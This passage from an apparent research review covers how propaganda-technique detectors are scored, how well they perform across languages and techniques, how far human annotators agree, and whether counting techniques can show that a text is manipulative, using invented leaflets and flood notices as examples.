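To calculate precision, the researchers set *h* to the length of the detector's span, add up the credit over all pairs, and divide by the number of spans the detector marked. To calculate recall, they set *h* to the length of the annotator's span and divide the total by the number of spans the annotator marked. Marking too much text therefore lowers a detector's precision, and marking too little lowers its recall.

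Suppose a detector reads the leaflet about the waterworks and marks three spans, which are set beside the annotator's three below.

| Annotator's span | Detector's span | Credit for precision | Credit for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shameful", loaded language, 8 characters | "its shameful plan", loaded language, 17 characters | 8 ÷ 17 = 0.47 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 |
| "Anyone who loves this nation will stand up and stop it", flag-waving, 54 characters | "loves this nation", flag-waving, 17 characters | 17 ÷ 17 = 1 | 17 ÷ 54 = 0.31 |
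| "If the sale goes through, our children will be drinking poison by winter", appeal to fear, 72 characters | "poison", loaded language, 6 characters | 0 | 0 |

Precision is 1.47 ÷ 3, or 0.49. Recall is 1.31 ÷ 3, or 0.44, and F1 is 0.46. If the labels did not matter, the word "poison" would add full credit for precision and a little for recall, and F1 would rise to 0.60. Finding spans is easier than finding and labeling them, so scores on the two tasks are not directly comparable.

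The detector still gets the technique count right, since it marks three spans, as the annotator does. A detector with a poor F1 can report the correct total because misses and false alarms can cancel out. Detectors with similar F1 scores can also report different totals. If every finding is either right or wrong, the number a detector reports equals the true number multiplied by its recall and divided by its precision. This holds roughly for spans with partial credit.

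In the 2021 competition, the HOMADOS team's detector had a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.40, while TeamFPAI's had 0.65 and 0.29. Their F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.40. But HOMADOS's detector would report about as many techniques as the annotators found, while TeamFPAI's would report fewer than half as many. Anyone who uses a detector to count techniques should therefore look at precision and recall separately.

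Comparisons between years also need care. The 2020 competition merged overlapping spans before scoring how well systems found them, and it ignored the labels. The organisers' report also prints the formulas for precision and recall with the two lengths swapped, so small differences between its scores and those of other years mean little.

### How well detectors do

The detectors of 2019 were built on BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of English text. Da San Martino and colleagues fine-tuned it by continuing its training on their labelled articles. The detector labels each word or piece of a word with one of the 18 techniques or with none. Since each word gets only one label, this kind of detector can't mark "poison" as both loaded language and part of a longer appeal to fear.

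Adding a second prediction, of whether the sentence as a whole contains any technique, improved the results slightly. When the model assigns high confidence to the answer "no", it discards any techniques it would have marked in that sentence. The best version reached an F1 of 0.39 for finding spans and 0.23 for finding and naming them. In a competition later that year that used the same 18 techniques, the best team reached 0.25 for finding and naming.

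Because of those results, the organisers of the 2020 competition split the task in two. A detector first had to find spans without naming the techniques in them, and in a separate part it was given the annotators' spans and had to name the technique in each. The figures here are the corrected ones the organisers published after finding a bug in their scoring software.

The Hitachi team was the best at finding spans, with an F1 of 0.52. It trained several language models to recognise spans, techniques and propagandistic sentences together, and combined their answers. ApplicaAI was the best at naming the technique used in each span, with an F1 of 0.64. It used its own detector to label extra text, then trained again on the result. For its span-finding entry, it labelled 500,000 extra sentences this way.

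The scores of 0.64 and 0.23 can't be compared directly because the tasks were different. ApplicaAI's system started from spans that people had already found, whereas a detector in real use has to find them itself. Naming the technique is also easier when a few labels dominate. The organisers' baseline for this part, which used only the length of each span, scored 0.25.

Dimitrov and colleagues had teams locate and name the techniques in the text of memes, and the best score was 0.48. When teams only had to list the techniques without locating them, the best score was 0.59. Memes are easier than longer texts in one respect, because they average fewer than two sentences and so leave little room for mistakes.

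Piskorski and colleagues made the clearest comparison of easy and hard versions of the task. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on many languages, to recognise the 23 techniques, then scored it in nine ways that varied how exactly it had to name and locate each technique.

| Where the detector must place the technique | Any technique at all | One of six groups | The exact technique |
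|---|---|---|---|
| In the right paragraph | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| In the right sentence | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| At the right words | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

A developer could truthfully report this detector's F1 as 0.83 or as 0.25. A detector with the higher score has some practical use, and Piskorski and colleagues suggest using one to pick out paragraphs for a human analyst to review. But articles in this corpus average about one technique per paragraph, so a program that flagged every paragraph would also score fairly well. A count by technique depends on the figures in the last column.

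A developer can also detect techniques by describing them in a prompt to a large language model, without training a model for the task. Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam, who built the ArPro corpus, tried this with GPT-4 in 2024. GPT-4 did far worse than models fine-tuned on the corpus, and its results declined as the task moved from judging whole paragraphs to marking spans.

More recent results are middling. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) tested several large language models without giving them worked examples. The models had to decide whether a sentence used a given strategy out of six broad ones and, in a separate test, list all the strategies in the sentence. The paper describes their performance as moderate and similar across languages, but both tasks were much easier than identifying which of 25 techniques appear in a text and marking the exact words that use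 them.

A newer model with the full guidelines and a set of labelled examples in its prompt may well do better than the models in either experiment, and it may outperform the fine-tuned detectors. But the results show that an LLM judge that is good at other tasks may still count techniques inaccurately, so anyone who uses one needs to test that model, with that prompt, against human labels.

The organisers of the 2020 competition warned that a detector may wrongly flag text as propaganda. They recommended using detectors to teach readers to spot techniques for themselves, which is close to what Miller wanted from his list. A false alarm does less harm in teaching than in scoring, because a pupil can look at the flagged phrase and disagree.

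### Which techniques they miss

ApplicaAI's winning system identified some techniques well and others very poorly. These are its F1 scores on the test articles when it was given the spans that annotators had marked.

| Technique | F1 |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.78 |
| Name calling or labelling | 0.76 |
| Flag-waving | 0.70 |
| Slogans | 0.59 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Doubt | 0.56 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | 0.51 |
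| Appeal to authority | 0.48 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.47 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | 0.39 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.37 |
| Whataboutism, straw man or red herring | 0.28 |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.23 |
| Bandwagon or reductio ad Hitlerum | 0.08 |

The system was worse at naming some techniques partly because it had few examples of them to learn from. The 2019 corpus, which supplied nearly all the training data, has more than 2,500 spans of loaded language and only 83 of bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum combined. But rarity can't explain all the differences. The corpus has more than three times as many exaggerations as slogans, yet the system was much worse at naming exaggerations. It also did worse on causal oversimplification than on the black-and-white fallacy, which is rarer.

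The main factor seems to be whether the wording alone reveals the technique. Readers can recognise a slogan by its wording, and flag-waving tends to mention a nation or its people. But a reader has to know how large something really is to recognise an exaggeration, what the opponent said to recognise a straw man, and what the other causes are to recognise an oversimplified cause. Da San Martino and colleagues tried to keep only techniques that an annotator can judge from the text alone, but several of these fit that rule badly.

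An overall F1 can hide such failures. The competitions mostly ranked teams by micro F1, which pools all the labels, so common techniques count most. Macro F1 averages the scores of the separate techniques, so bandwagon counts as much as loaded language. For the memes, Dimitrov and colleagues included a baseline that always gave the answer "loaded language". Its micro F1 was 0.37 and its macro F1 was 0.03. The winning team had 0.59 and 0.29.

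Loaded language will probably make up an even larger share of the techniques counted by a detector of this kind than it does of the human labels, because it is the most common technique and the one the detector identifies best. Fallacies that mislead people through bad reasoning will add little to the count. A speaker who switched from insults to straw men would get a lower count but might be no more honest.

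### New outlets, languages and topics

The 2020 scores probably overstate how well the detectors work, because the test articles came from the same outlets as the training articles. Even so, some systems did much worse on the final test than on the practice articles. The team syrapropa led the practice ranking for finding spans with an F1 of 0.53, then scored 0.37 on the test and came 25th. The organisers suspected overfitting, meaning that the system had adapted to quirks of the practice articles, on which teams could make unlimited submissions. At least three experts had also checked the test labels in an extra round, so a change in labelling may explain some of the fall.

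Such a detector can't be expected to score as well on a different kind of text. Researchers still run detectors on articles written by language models, as in *When Agents Persuade* (2026), but a detector's results on news written by people don't show how accurate it is on those articles.

Models are less accurate at naming techniques in a language they weren't trained on, but much of what they learn seems to carry over from one European language to another. Piskorski and colleagues gave their model the spans that annotators had marked in English articles and had it name the techniques. It scored 0.57 after training on English alone, 0.58 after training on all six languages, and 0.49 when English was left out of the training data.

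*KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023), by a competing team, reports that the organisers' 26,663 sample paragraphs contained no examples of some techniques in some languages. A detector has to learn those cases entirely from other languages. Detection is also uneven for common techniques such as loaded language. In three parts of the Slavic corpus, a simple classifier that looks at short sequences of letters had F1 scores of 0.68, 0.60 and 0.32 for that technique.

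Topics may cause a similar problem. In the 2023 corpus, certain techniques were especially characteristic of articles on certain topics: casting doubt for COVID-19, appeals to values for abortion, and appeals to fear for migration. A detector trained on these articles could learn to associate migration with appeals to fear and then wrongly flag a calm report on border statistics. The scores by language don't test for this, since the training and test articles covered much the same topics.

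Errors in a technique count matter most when they differ between the things being compared. When Piskorski and colleagues' multilingual detector named the exact techniques in each sentence, its precision and recall were 0.34 and 0.32 in Russian, and 0.36 and 0.22 in Polish. By the rule for converting these into totals, the detector would report about 96 per cent of the true number of techniques in Russian and 61 per cent in Polish. If a Russian and a Polish newspaper used techniques at the same rate, the Russian one would appear to use them nearly 60 per cent more often.

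## Do annotators agree on which techniques a text uses?

Researchers score detectors against human labels, which they treat as correct. If two trained annotators mark different techniques in the same article, a detector that perfectly imitates one of them will score badly against the other. The number of techniques counted will also depend on who annotated the article, unless the annotators' differences cancel out.

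### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same answer, is misleading when techniques are rare. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 sentences and each marks 10 as containing an appeal to fear, but only 5 sentences are marked by both.

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does not | 5 | 85 | 90 |
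| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two annotators give the same answer for 90 of the 100 sentences, so raw agreement is 90 per cent. But in 85 of those 90, neither marked a technique. If each annotator marked 10 sentences at random, the chance that both marked a given sentence would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and the chance that neither did would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. They would agree on about 82 sentences by chance.

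Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

A mediocre agreement coefficient, like a detector's mediocre F1, can occur even when the totals match. Both annotators in the example would report a technique count of 10. Checking how reliable the count is requires comparing the annotators' totals for each text.

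Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, including when some of them have labelled only part of the material. It starts from disagreement:

> α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the annotators disagree on 10 per cent of sentences and would disagree on 18.1 per cent by chance, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. The usual advice is to rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.8, to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and to draw no conclusions below 0.667.

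Raw agreement can be high even when alpha is low. Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, had three annotators assign each of 355 propagandistic tweets about the war in Ukraine to one of three broad groups of techniques. At least two of the three annotators chose the same group for 88 per cent of the tweets, but alpha was only 0.21. Three people choosing among three groups at random would produce a matching pair 78 per cent of the time.

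Kappa and alpha are awkward for spans, because annotators who select their own stretches of text have no fixed list of items to agree on. Many researchers use gamma instead. To compute it, software pairs one annotator's spans with the other's so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch is larger when paired spans start or end further apart, and each unpaired span adds a penalty. Researchers can also score the labels by adding to the mismatch when paired spans have different ones. Gamma is 1 minus the ratio of this total to the mismatch in randomly shuffled annotations.

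Da San Martino and colleagues chose gamma partly because it can handle overlaps, such as a loaded word inside a longer expression of doubt. They also call it a pessimistic measure, so a gamma of 0.5 is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.5.

### Agreement with a shared answer

Before labelling the 2019 corpus, Da San Martino and colleagues had four professional annotators mark six articles independently. Gamma was 0.34 for the spans and 0.31 for spans with their techniques. They considered this low, which is why they added the consolidators who discussed each article with its two annotators. These are the results for the full corpus:

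| Who is compared | Spans | Spans with techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 and 2, before discussion | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Annotators 3 and 4, before discussion | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Annotator 1 and the final labels | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Annotator 2 and the final labels | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Annotator 3 and the final labels | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 4 and the final labels | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Only the first two rows measure agreement between people working independently. The other rows compare each annotator's first labels with final labels that the annotator helped to decide, so they show how much of the first attempt remained after discussion. A different consolidator might have reached different final labels and still produced figures just as high. To test the final labels, a second team with its own consolidator would have to label the same articles from scratch.

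Later papers don't always make this clear. Da San Martino and colleagues' report on the 2020 competition gives an average gamma of 0.6 and explains that it compares annotators with the final labels. But *When Agents Persuade* describes the scores for spans with techniques as "rising" from 0.24–0.28 to 0.39–0.74 after consolidation, which sounds as if the same pairs of people had come to agree.

ArPro, the Arabic news corpus, allows a cleaner comparison because its creators asked the same simple question at both stages of labelling: whether a paragraph contained any technique. In *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?*, Hasanain, Ahmed and Alam (2024) had three annotators mark each of 8,000 paragraphs. Two consolidators then reviewed the results together, resolved disagreements and added techniques that all three had missed. Alpha for whether a paragraph contained any technique was 0.30 among the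 annotators and averaged 0.62 between each annotator and the final labels. Alpha for which techniques it contained was 0.24 and 0.38, respectively.

Consolidation may well have improved the ArPro labels, since experienced people checked them and filled gaps. But the consolidators could see the annotators' spans from the start, which would raise agreement even if their own judgment were no better. *ProBel* (2026), a newer dataset that includes the Arabic labels, reports a gamma of 0.546 for them, which also measures agreement with the consolidators. Gamma varied widely around the average, from 0.26 to 0.71 across the seven ArPro annotators.

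Annotators can also agree because a language model, rather than a consolidator, gave them the same answer. Sahitaj and colleagues asked three annotators to choose the main technique in each tweet from a list of 14. Alpha was 0.12, and all three agreed on less than 8 per cent of the tweets. In a second study, the annotators first saw spans and labels suggested by a Llama model. Alpha rose to 0.59, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41.

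Sahitaj and colleagues hid the model's overall label for each tweet to keep the annotators' choices independent, but annotators could often have inferred it from the suggested spans. In tweets with at least three suggested spans, the label on the first span matched the hidden overall label 77 per cent of the time. The annotators' majority choice agreed with the model's overall label with a kappa of 0.84. The second study also used a different selection of tweets and replaced one annotator, so the suggestions may not explain the whole improvement. Sahitaj and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough thought.

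Discussion between equals also helps annotators agree. Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, had two experts mark 20 kinds of fallacy in 1,440 Italian social media posts. The experts worked in five rounds, discussed their differences after each, and needed about 380 hours. Their final agreement was 0.62 for finding spans and 0.54 for classifying them.

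Even after that discussion, one expert marked 147 false analogies and the other 92, although their overall totals differed by less than 10 per cent. To conclude that one politician uses false analogies more often than another, a researcher would need to find a difference much larger than the one between these annotators.

Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, report agreement of 0.63 for a corpus of Indian news. This is an F1 score for overlapping spans and is not corrected for chance. It comes from only 20 articles with 46 spans, out of 1,266 articles with 3,922 spans. They deliberately included ambiguous cases, so agreement on typical articles may be higher, but it is hard to tell from so few spans.

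### Forty annotators and six languages

The corpus behind the 2023 competition had far more annotators than the others. *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) reports an alpha of 0.34 before curators reviewed the labels, about half the minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement was this low even though the annotators had long guidelines, did online exercises and trial annotations, and each pair received weekly reports on where they differed.

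Differences in skill explain part of the low agreement. Alpha was 0.42 among the stronger annotators and 0.25 among the weaker ones. The two curators who had labelled the same documents before becoming curators reached 0.59. Because they had worked independently, this is the best evidence of how consistent the final labels might be, but it comes from only two people and is still below 0.667.

Stefanovitch and Piskorski also calculated how often two annotators who had marked nearly the same stretch of text gave it different labels. In this analysis, the stronger half of the annotators is the half with the highest average kappa.

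| Technique | Conflicting labels, all annotators | Conflicting labels, stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Red herring | 50% | 60% |
| Whataboutism | 50% | 50% |
| Repetition | 44% | 67% |
| Doubt | 43% | 29% |
| Obfuscation | 40% | 60% |
| False dilemma | 40% | 15% |
| Name calling | 8% | 10% |
| Loaded language | 4% | 5% |

Some of the percentages for rare techniques probably rest on a handful of spans. Still, the pattern suggests that different techniques need different remedies. The stronger annotators had little trouble with false dilemmas, so more training should help the other annotators. But the stronger annotators did worse than the group as a whole on repetition, which Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute to guidelines that combined two very different definitions of it.

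The calculation leaves out words that only one annotator marked, so the low figure for loaded language does not show that annotators agree on which words are loaded. Ramponi and colleagues, using a measure based on gamma, found below-average agreement on loaded language (0.44) and the highest agreement on doubt (0.71). A technique that is hard to label in one corpus can evidently be easy to label in another, depending on the definitions, the texts and how researchers measure agreement.

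Ordinary coefficients also require annotators to label the same documents. A Polish annotator and an Italian one never do, and even within a language, most pairs in this project shared few or no articles. Stefanovitch and Piskorski therefore proposed a measure called Holistic IAA (inter-annotator agreement). It uses a multilingual language model to turn each marked passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers whatever their language. It then finds pairs of similar passages marked by different annotators and calculates how often their labels match.

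They tested it by using it to rank annotators by how much they agreed with one another, then comparing that ranking with one based on kappa. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the match was 0.80 when both measures used the same documents. The match fell to 0.20 when the new measure used only documents the annotators had not shared, which is the situation it was designed for.

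The measure is more useful for finding errors. Stefanovitch and Piskorski checked 502 pairs of passages it had flagged for conflicting labels, and in 53 per cent the meanings were close enough to be worth a curator's attention. The passages in the other pairs were unrelated. The measure can't find techniques that an annotator missed, since it covers only passages somebody marked.

After the first round of curation, 57 per cent of the similar passages in the corpus had matching labels. This fell to 32 per cent when loaded language and name calling, which make up nearly half of the annotations, were excluded. Some of the fall is expected, because Holistic IAA does not correct for chance agreement, which is more common when two labels dominate. But the fall also suggests that overall agreement is a poor guide to agreement on the rarer techniques, which include most of the fallacies.

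### Why annotators disagree

Oversights caused most of the disagreement in the 2019 corpus. Before discussion, 11,122 spans had been marked by only one of the two annotators. The teams kept 5,921 of these and rejected the rest. If each span they kept became one span in the final corpus, one of the two professionals had overlooked about four-fifths of the techniques in it. Conflicting labels mattered much less, since requiring the techniques to match as well as the spans lowered gamma by only 0.06.

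Missed spans directly lower a technique count. The teams kept 70 per cent of the spans that only annotator 1 marked, but 48 per cent of those that only annotator 2 marked. Yet annotator 2's work was closer to the final labels overall. Annotator 1 was probably cautious and missed many spans, while annotator 2 marked more and was wrong more often. If so, they would have reported quite different counts for the same articles.

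Annotators also disagree about where a technique begins and ends. In *ConspirED* (2025), a dataset of conspiracy theories, one annotator consistently marked longer passages than the other. Agreement (gamma) was 0.49 for the boundaries alone and 0.57 when the labels counted too, so the two agreed more on which techniques they had found than on how much text to mark. Such differences have little effect on a count of spans, unless one person marks a whole paragraph once and another marks four phrases in it. They matter more if the score is the share of a text's words that belong to a technique.

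Overlapping definitions have the opposite effect, since they can change the count for each technique without changing the total. Stefanovitch and Piskorski searched their corpus for passages similar to an Italian word for "fascists". Annotators had labelled the Italian and German matches as loaded language, the Polish ones as name calling and a Russian one as repetition. All these labels are defensible, but someone who counted name calling by language would conclude that Polish writers use it more, when the difference might come entirely from the annotators' habits.

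Recognising other techniques depends on more than the marked words. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* describes the ones its annotators found hardest in parliamentary debates and social media posts. In a long debate, a change of subject can seem relevant, so annotators have to remember the original question to recognise a red herring. A false equivalence looks balanced to anyone who doesn't know the issue well. To recognise obfuscation, annotators have to notice that a passage that sounds meaningful contains no definite claim.

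The 2023 guidelines prohibited annotators from using outside knowledge, but some of the media analysts used it anyway, and some confused looking for techniques with checking facts. Stefanovitch and Piskorski think that departures from the guidelines like these, rather than subjective perception, caused most of the disagreement. Prohibiting outside knowledge should make labels more consistent, because annotators know different things, but it also requires the people best able to recognise a misleading simplification to ignore what they know about the subject.

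Politics is the most worrying cause, because agreement figures can hide it. Da San Martino and colleagues avoided crowdsourcing partly because people tend to overlook propaganda they agree with, and research on similar tasks also suggests that politics affects annotators' judgments. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) cites a study by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer in which people coding political statements relied on the name of the party that made them. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) describes experiments in which coders' ideology and political knowledge interfered with their judgment of political positions. According to *EVINCE* (2024), a 2016 study by Budak and colleagues found that Republicans often considered news about Republican scandals negatively biased, while Democrats considered it neutral.

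These studies concern political positions and bias in the news, so they don't show how large the effect is when annotators label propaganda techniques. Professional annotators with detailed definitions may be less susceptible than members of the public. But if all the annotators on a team share the same politics, they will tend to overlook the same appeals to fear, and their agreement will be high. Afroz and colleagues recruited nine annotators with differing ideological views, so such a bias could at least show up as disagreement. A stronger test would have annotators from each political side label matched texts from both sides, then compare how many techniques each group finds.

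### Keeping both answers

Many researchers who work with human labels now argue that disagreement between annotators is useful information, and that forcing them to agree on one answer discards it. Ramponi and colleagues applied this view to fallacies. The two expert annotators discussed their labels and corrected mistakes and lapses of attention, but kept their own labels where they interpreted the text differently. The published dataset contains both experts' labels. Ramponi and colleagues score a detector against each expert's labels separately and average the results, so it does not have to match a single "correct" version.

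Ramponi and colleagues have some evidence that carelessness doesn't fully explain the remaining differences. Agreement before discussion improved from round to round as the experts learned from each other, but agreement after discussion stayed between about 0.6 and 0.7 for spans. The experts also became less willing to give way in the later rounds. The researchers suspect this was because the experts understood the fallacies better and so had firmer reasons for their choices.

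This approach works only if someone first separates mistakes from interpretations. The 2019 teams accepted about half of the spans that only one person had marked. Many of the initial differences in that corpus were therefore oversights or false alarms, and keeping them all would preserve errors. Two experts are also too few to show whether other readers share an unusual reading. Ramponi and colleagues acknowledge that crowdsourcing would have brought in more perspectives, but they chose experts for reliability.

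The main drawback of keeping both sets of labels is that a technique count is no longer a single number. A researcher has to report that the Italian posts contain between 92 and 147 false analogies, or give the average and say how far apart the annotators were. Reporting the disagreement is more honest, but the result is much harder to use for ranking newspapers or setting a limit. If two texts have overlapping ranges, the researcher may be unable to say which uses the technique more.

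### Asking an easier question

Another response is to ask annotators only whether a sentence, paragraph or post contains any technique, or which broad group the technique belongs to, instead of asking them for the exact words and technique.

Among people working without help, agreement rises modestly when the distinctions are less detailed. Alpha for ArPro rose from 0.24 to 0.30 when the question changed from which techniques a paragraph used to whether it used any. For the tweets, it rose from 0.12 to 0.21 when 14 techniques were combined into three groups. All four figures are far below 0.667.

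Some projects with coarse labels report much better agreement. *Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024) reports that one team's ten annotators reached an average kappa of 0.70 for propaganda in a 2024 competition on labelling news posts about the war in Gaza. That was among the best results, and agreement varied widely across the six teams that labelled propaganda. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024), the organisers' overview, attributes this variation to how subjective and complex the task is.

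*HQP* (2023) describes the yes-or-no labels on the collection from which Sahitaj and colleagues took their tweets. It repeated a preparatory round of annotation until alpha passed 0.8. During the main annotation, it discarded and repeated any batch in which two workers had a kappa of 0.4 or less. Both steps can improve quality, but they also select for agreement, so the procedure itself produced some of the high agreement.

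The instructions for HQP made the decision easier in another way. Annotators had to treat pro-Russian slogans in the context of the war as propaganda, for example. Two people can apply that rule consistently because they only need to recognise which side a slogan supports. The rule would not cover a pro-Ukrainian slogan that used the same technique. The labels may work well for finding Russian propaganda, but counting them is not a neutral way to measure how people persuade.

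In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026) obtained the highest alpha for broad groups of techniques, 0.78 for six categories in tweets. Their four annotators could see the more detailed span labels while choosing a category, so much of the task was sorting existing labels into groups, which is easier than finding techniques in an unmarked tweet.

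Stähelin and colleagues also tried labels for what a tweet's author was trying to achieve, such as shifting blame or justifying aggression. Kappa was 0.31 for these labels, compared with 0.59 for technique labels. The real gap is probably smaller, because 0.59 is also the alpha that Sahitaj and colleagues obtained with machine suggestions. Still, a plausible explanation for the lower agreement is that one tweet can shift blame and discredit an opponent at once, and people disagree about which is the main purpose. Intentions are arguably closer than techniques to what most people mean by manipulation, so a team that chose its labels for agreement alone could end up measuring something further from what it intended.

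With coarse labels, readers also lose the marked phrases they could check for themselves, and larger units make counts less informative. In the Slavic corpus, 50 per cent of the Bulgarian sentences contain at least one technique. If techniques were scattered over sentences at random, 97 per cent of five-sentence paragraphs would contain at least one. Two annotators could then agree on nearly every paragraph by always answering "yes", but a count of those answers would hardly distinguish one speech from another.

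## Does the presence of a technique show that a text is manipulative?

Even if annotators agreed on every span in a text, they would know only which techniques it contains, not whether it is manipulative. Two invented texts about the same danger show how counting techniques can overstate or understate how manipulative a text is.

The river is rising in the town with the waterworks. The flood service expects it to reach 5.2 metres by midnight, and the embankment on Mill Street is only 4.5 metres high. The service sends residents an accurate warning:

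> Leave Mill Street now. The river will come over the embankment by midnight, and it will drown anyone still in a basement. The chief engineer says the wall cannot hold. Your neighbours have already gone. You have two choices tonight: leave, or risk drowning. Leave Mill Street now.

A laundry on Mill Street needs its night shift. The manager has read the forecast, but he leaves it out of the notice he sends to his workers. Everything he does tell them is true:

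> The river stood at 3.1 metres at noon today. The embankment on Mill Street is 4.5 metres high. The river has passed 4 metres three times since 1990, and each time the street stayed dry. The night shift will begin at ten, as usual.

An annotator using the 2019 list might mark seven spans in the warning. The sentence about drowning in basements is an appeal to fear. The engineer's opinion is an appeal to authority, since the residents get no other evidence about the wall, and the remark about the neighbours is an example of bandwagon. The sentence about two choices is both a black-and-white fallacy and a second appeal to fear. "Leave Mill Street now" counts twice as repetition. The warning therefore has 14.6 techniques per hundred words, more than twice the rate of the leaflet about the waterworks, while the manager's notice has none.

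If a high count means manipulation, the warning is a false positive and the notice is a false negative. A stricter annotator might remove some labels from the warning, for instance by not calling a choice between two options a fallacy when there really are only two. But that annotator would have to know about the flood, and the guidelines for the 2023 corpus prohibited the use of outside knowledge. A more lenient annotator who had seen the forecast would still have nothing to label as minimisation in the notice, because no phrase in it makes anything sound smaller than it is.

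### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers who define manipulation mostly appeal to facts that a reader can't find in the text. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as hidden influence, meaning that a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

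On this account, the manager manipulates his workers, because they don't know that he has steered them by leaving something out. The flood service doesn't manipulate anyone, because every reader can tell that it wants to alarm people into leaving. An annotator who has only the two texts doesn't know what the manager intended or what his workers noticed. The account also raises a problem for lists of techniques, since a phrase that annotators spot easily may be easy for the audience to spot too.

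Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be completely open. He borrows the case of a father who tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, knowing that she will feel guilty and cancel the trip. In another case, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one openly tempts the other, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at hidden influence, because people who know about an influence can allow for it. Klenk objects that the same behavior would then stop counting as manipulation whenever the target saw through it. This is a strong objection for anyone assessing a speaker or a chatbot.

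Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), looks instead at the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. In 1996 he proposed that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulators try to make people fall short of these standards. Fear suits people whose basements are about to flood, so the warning is not manipulative. The same message would be manipulative if the flood service sent it on a dry day to clear the street for a film crew, although it would contain just as many techniques.

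Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether the belief or emotion must really be faulty or whether the manipulator must regard it as faulty. The approach also has difficulty with nagging and emotional blackmail, which can work without giving anyone a false belief. Noggle's 2025 version covers them by adding another kind of mistake, in which people give in and act against their own better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince other philosophers.

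Others treat pressure as a separate form of manipulation if it attaches a penalty to refusal without quite forcing anyone to comply. Annotators can learn more from the text in these cases, because people usually have to put a threat into words. Suppose the manager had added that anyone who stayed at home would lose a week's bonus. An annotator could mark that sentence, but whether it is a nuisance, manipulative pressure or outright coercion depends on the workers' alternatives, such as savings or another job. The annotator would also need to know who controls the consequences of refusing. The flood service's message that staying may kill residents is a warning rather than a threat because the danger comes from the river.

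Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk now prefers the word "indifferent", because "careless" wrongly suggests that manipulators are lazy. He discusses a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she has worked out that arguments win elections. On his view she is manipulating them, although a reader might find nothing wrong with the speech. An official who would have said anything to empty Mill Street would also be manipulating its residents, even if the warning was true. Klenk suspects that careless influence is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children.

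The next table keeps the manager's notice the same, word for word, and changes only the facts around it.

| Facts around the notice | Hidden influence? | Attempt to create a faulty state of mind? | Careless influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has read the forecast and leaves it out so that the workers will come in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He has not seen the forecast and gives the figures because he honestly thinks they show that the street is safe | No | Disputed | No |
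| He leaves the forecast out, but the workers have heard it on the radio and see what he is doing | Attempted only | Yes | Yes |
| The forecast is for the river to fall, and he gives the figures to show the workers why they will be safe | No | No | No |

The technique count is zero in every row. The second row is disputed because the manager produces a false belief that he thinks is true.

Intent is especially hard to establish when the speaker is a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different notifications and layouts and keeps whatever makes people buy or vote as its owner wants. Such an algorithm could easily end up using methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation doesn't require intent, while others conclude that machines manipulate only in a looser sense.

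Klenk avoids the problem by asking why a method was chosen. A system that recommends videos to keep people watching does not choose them to show people good reasons to watch. He admits that his definition is hard to turn into a measurement and might class too many AI systems as manipulative. As a first step, he suggests comparing the method someone used with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons. A manager who wanted his workers to decide well would have given them the forecast. An assessor could make that comparison only after finding out that the forecast existed.

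### Sound appeals to authority, fear and character

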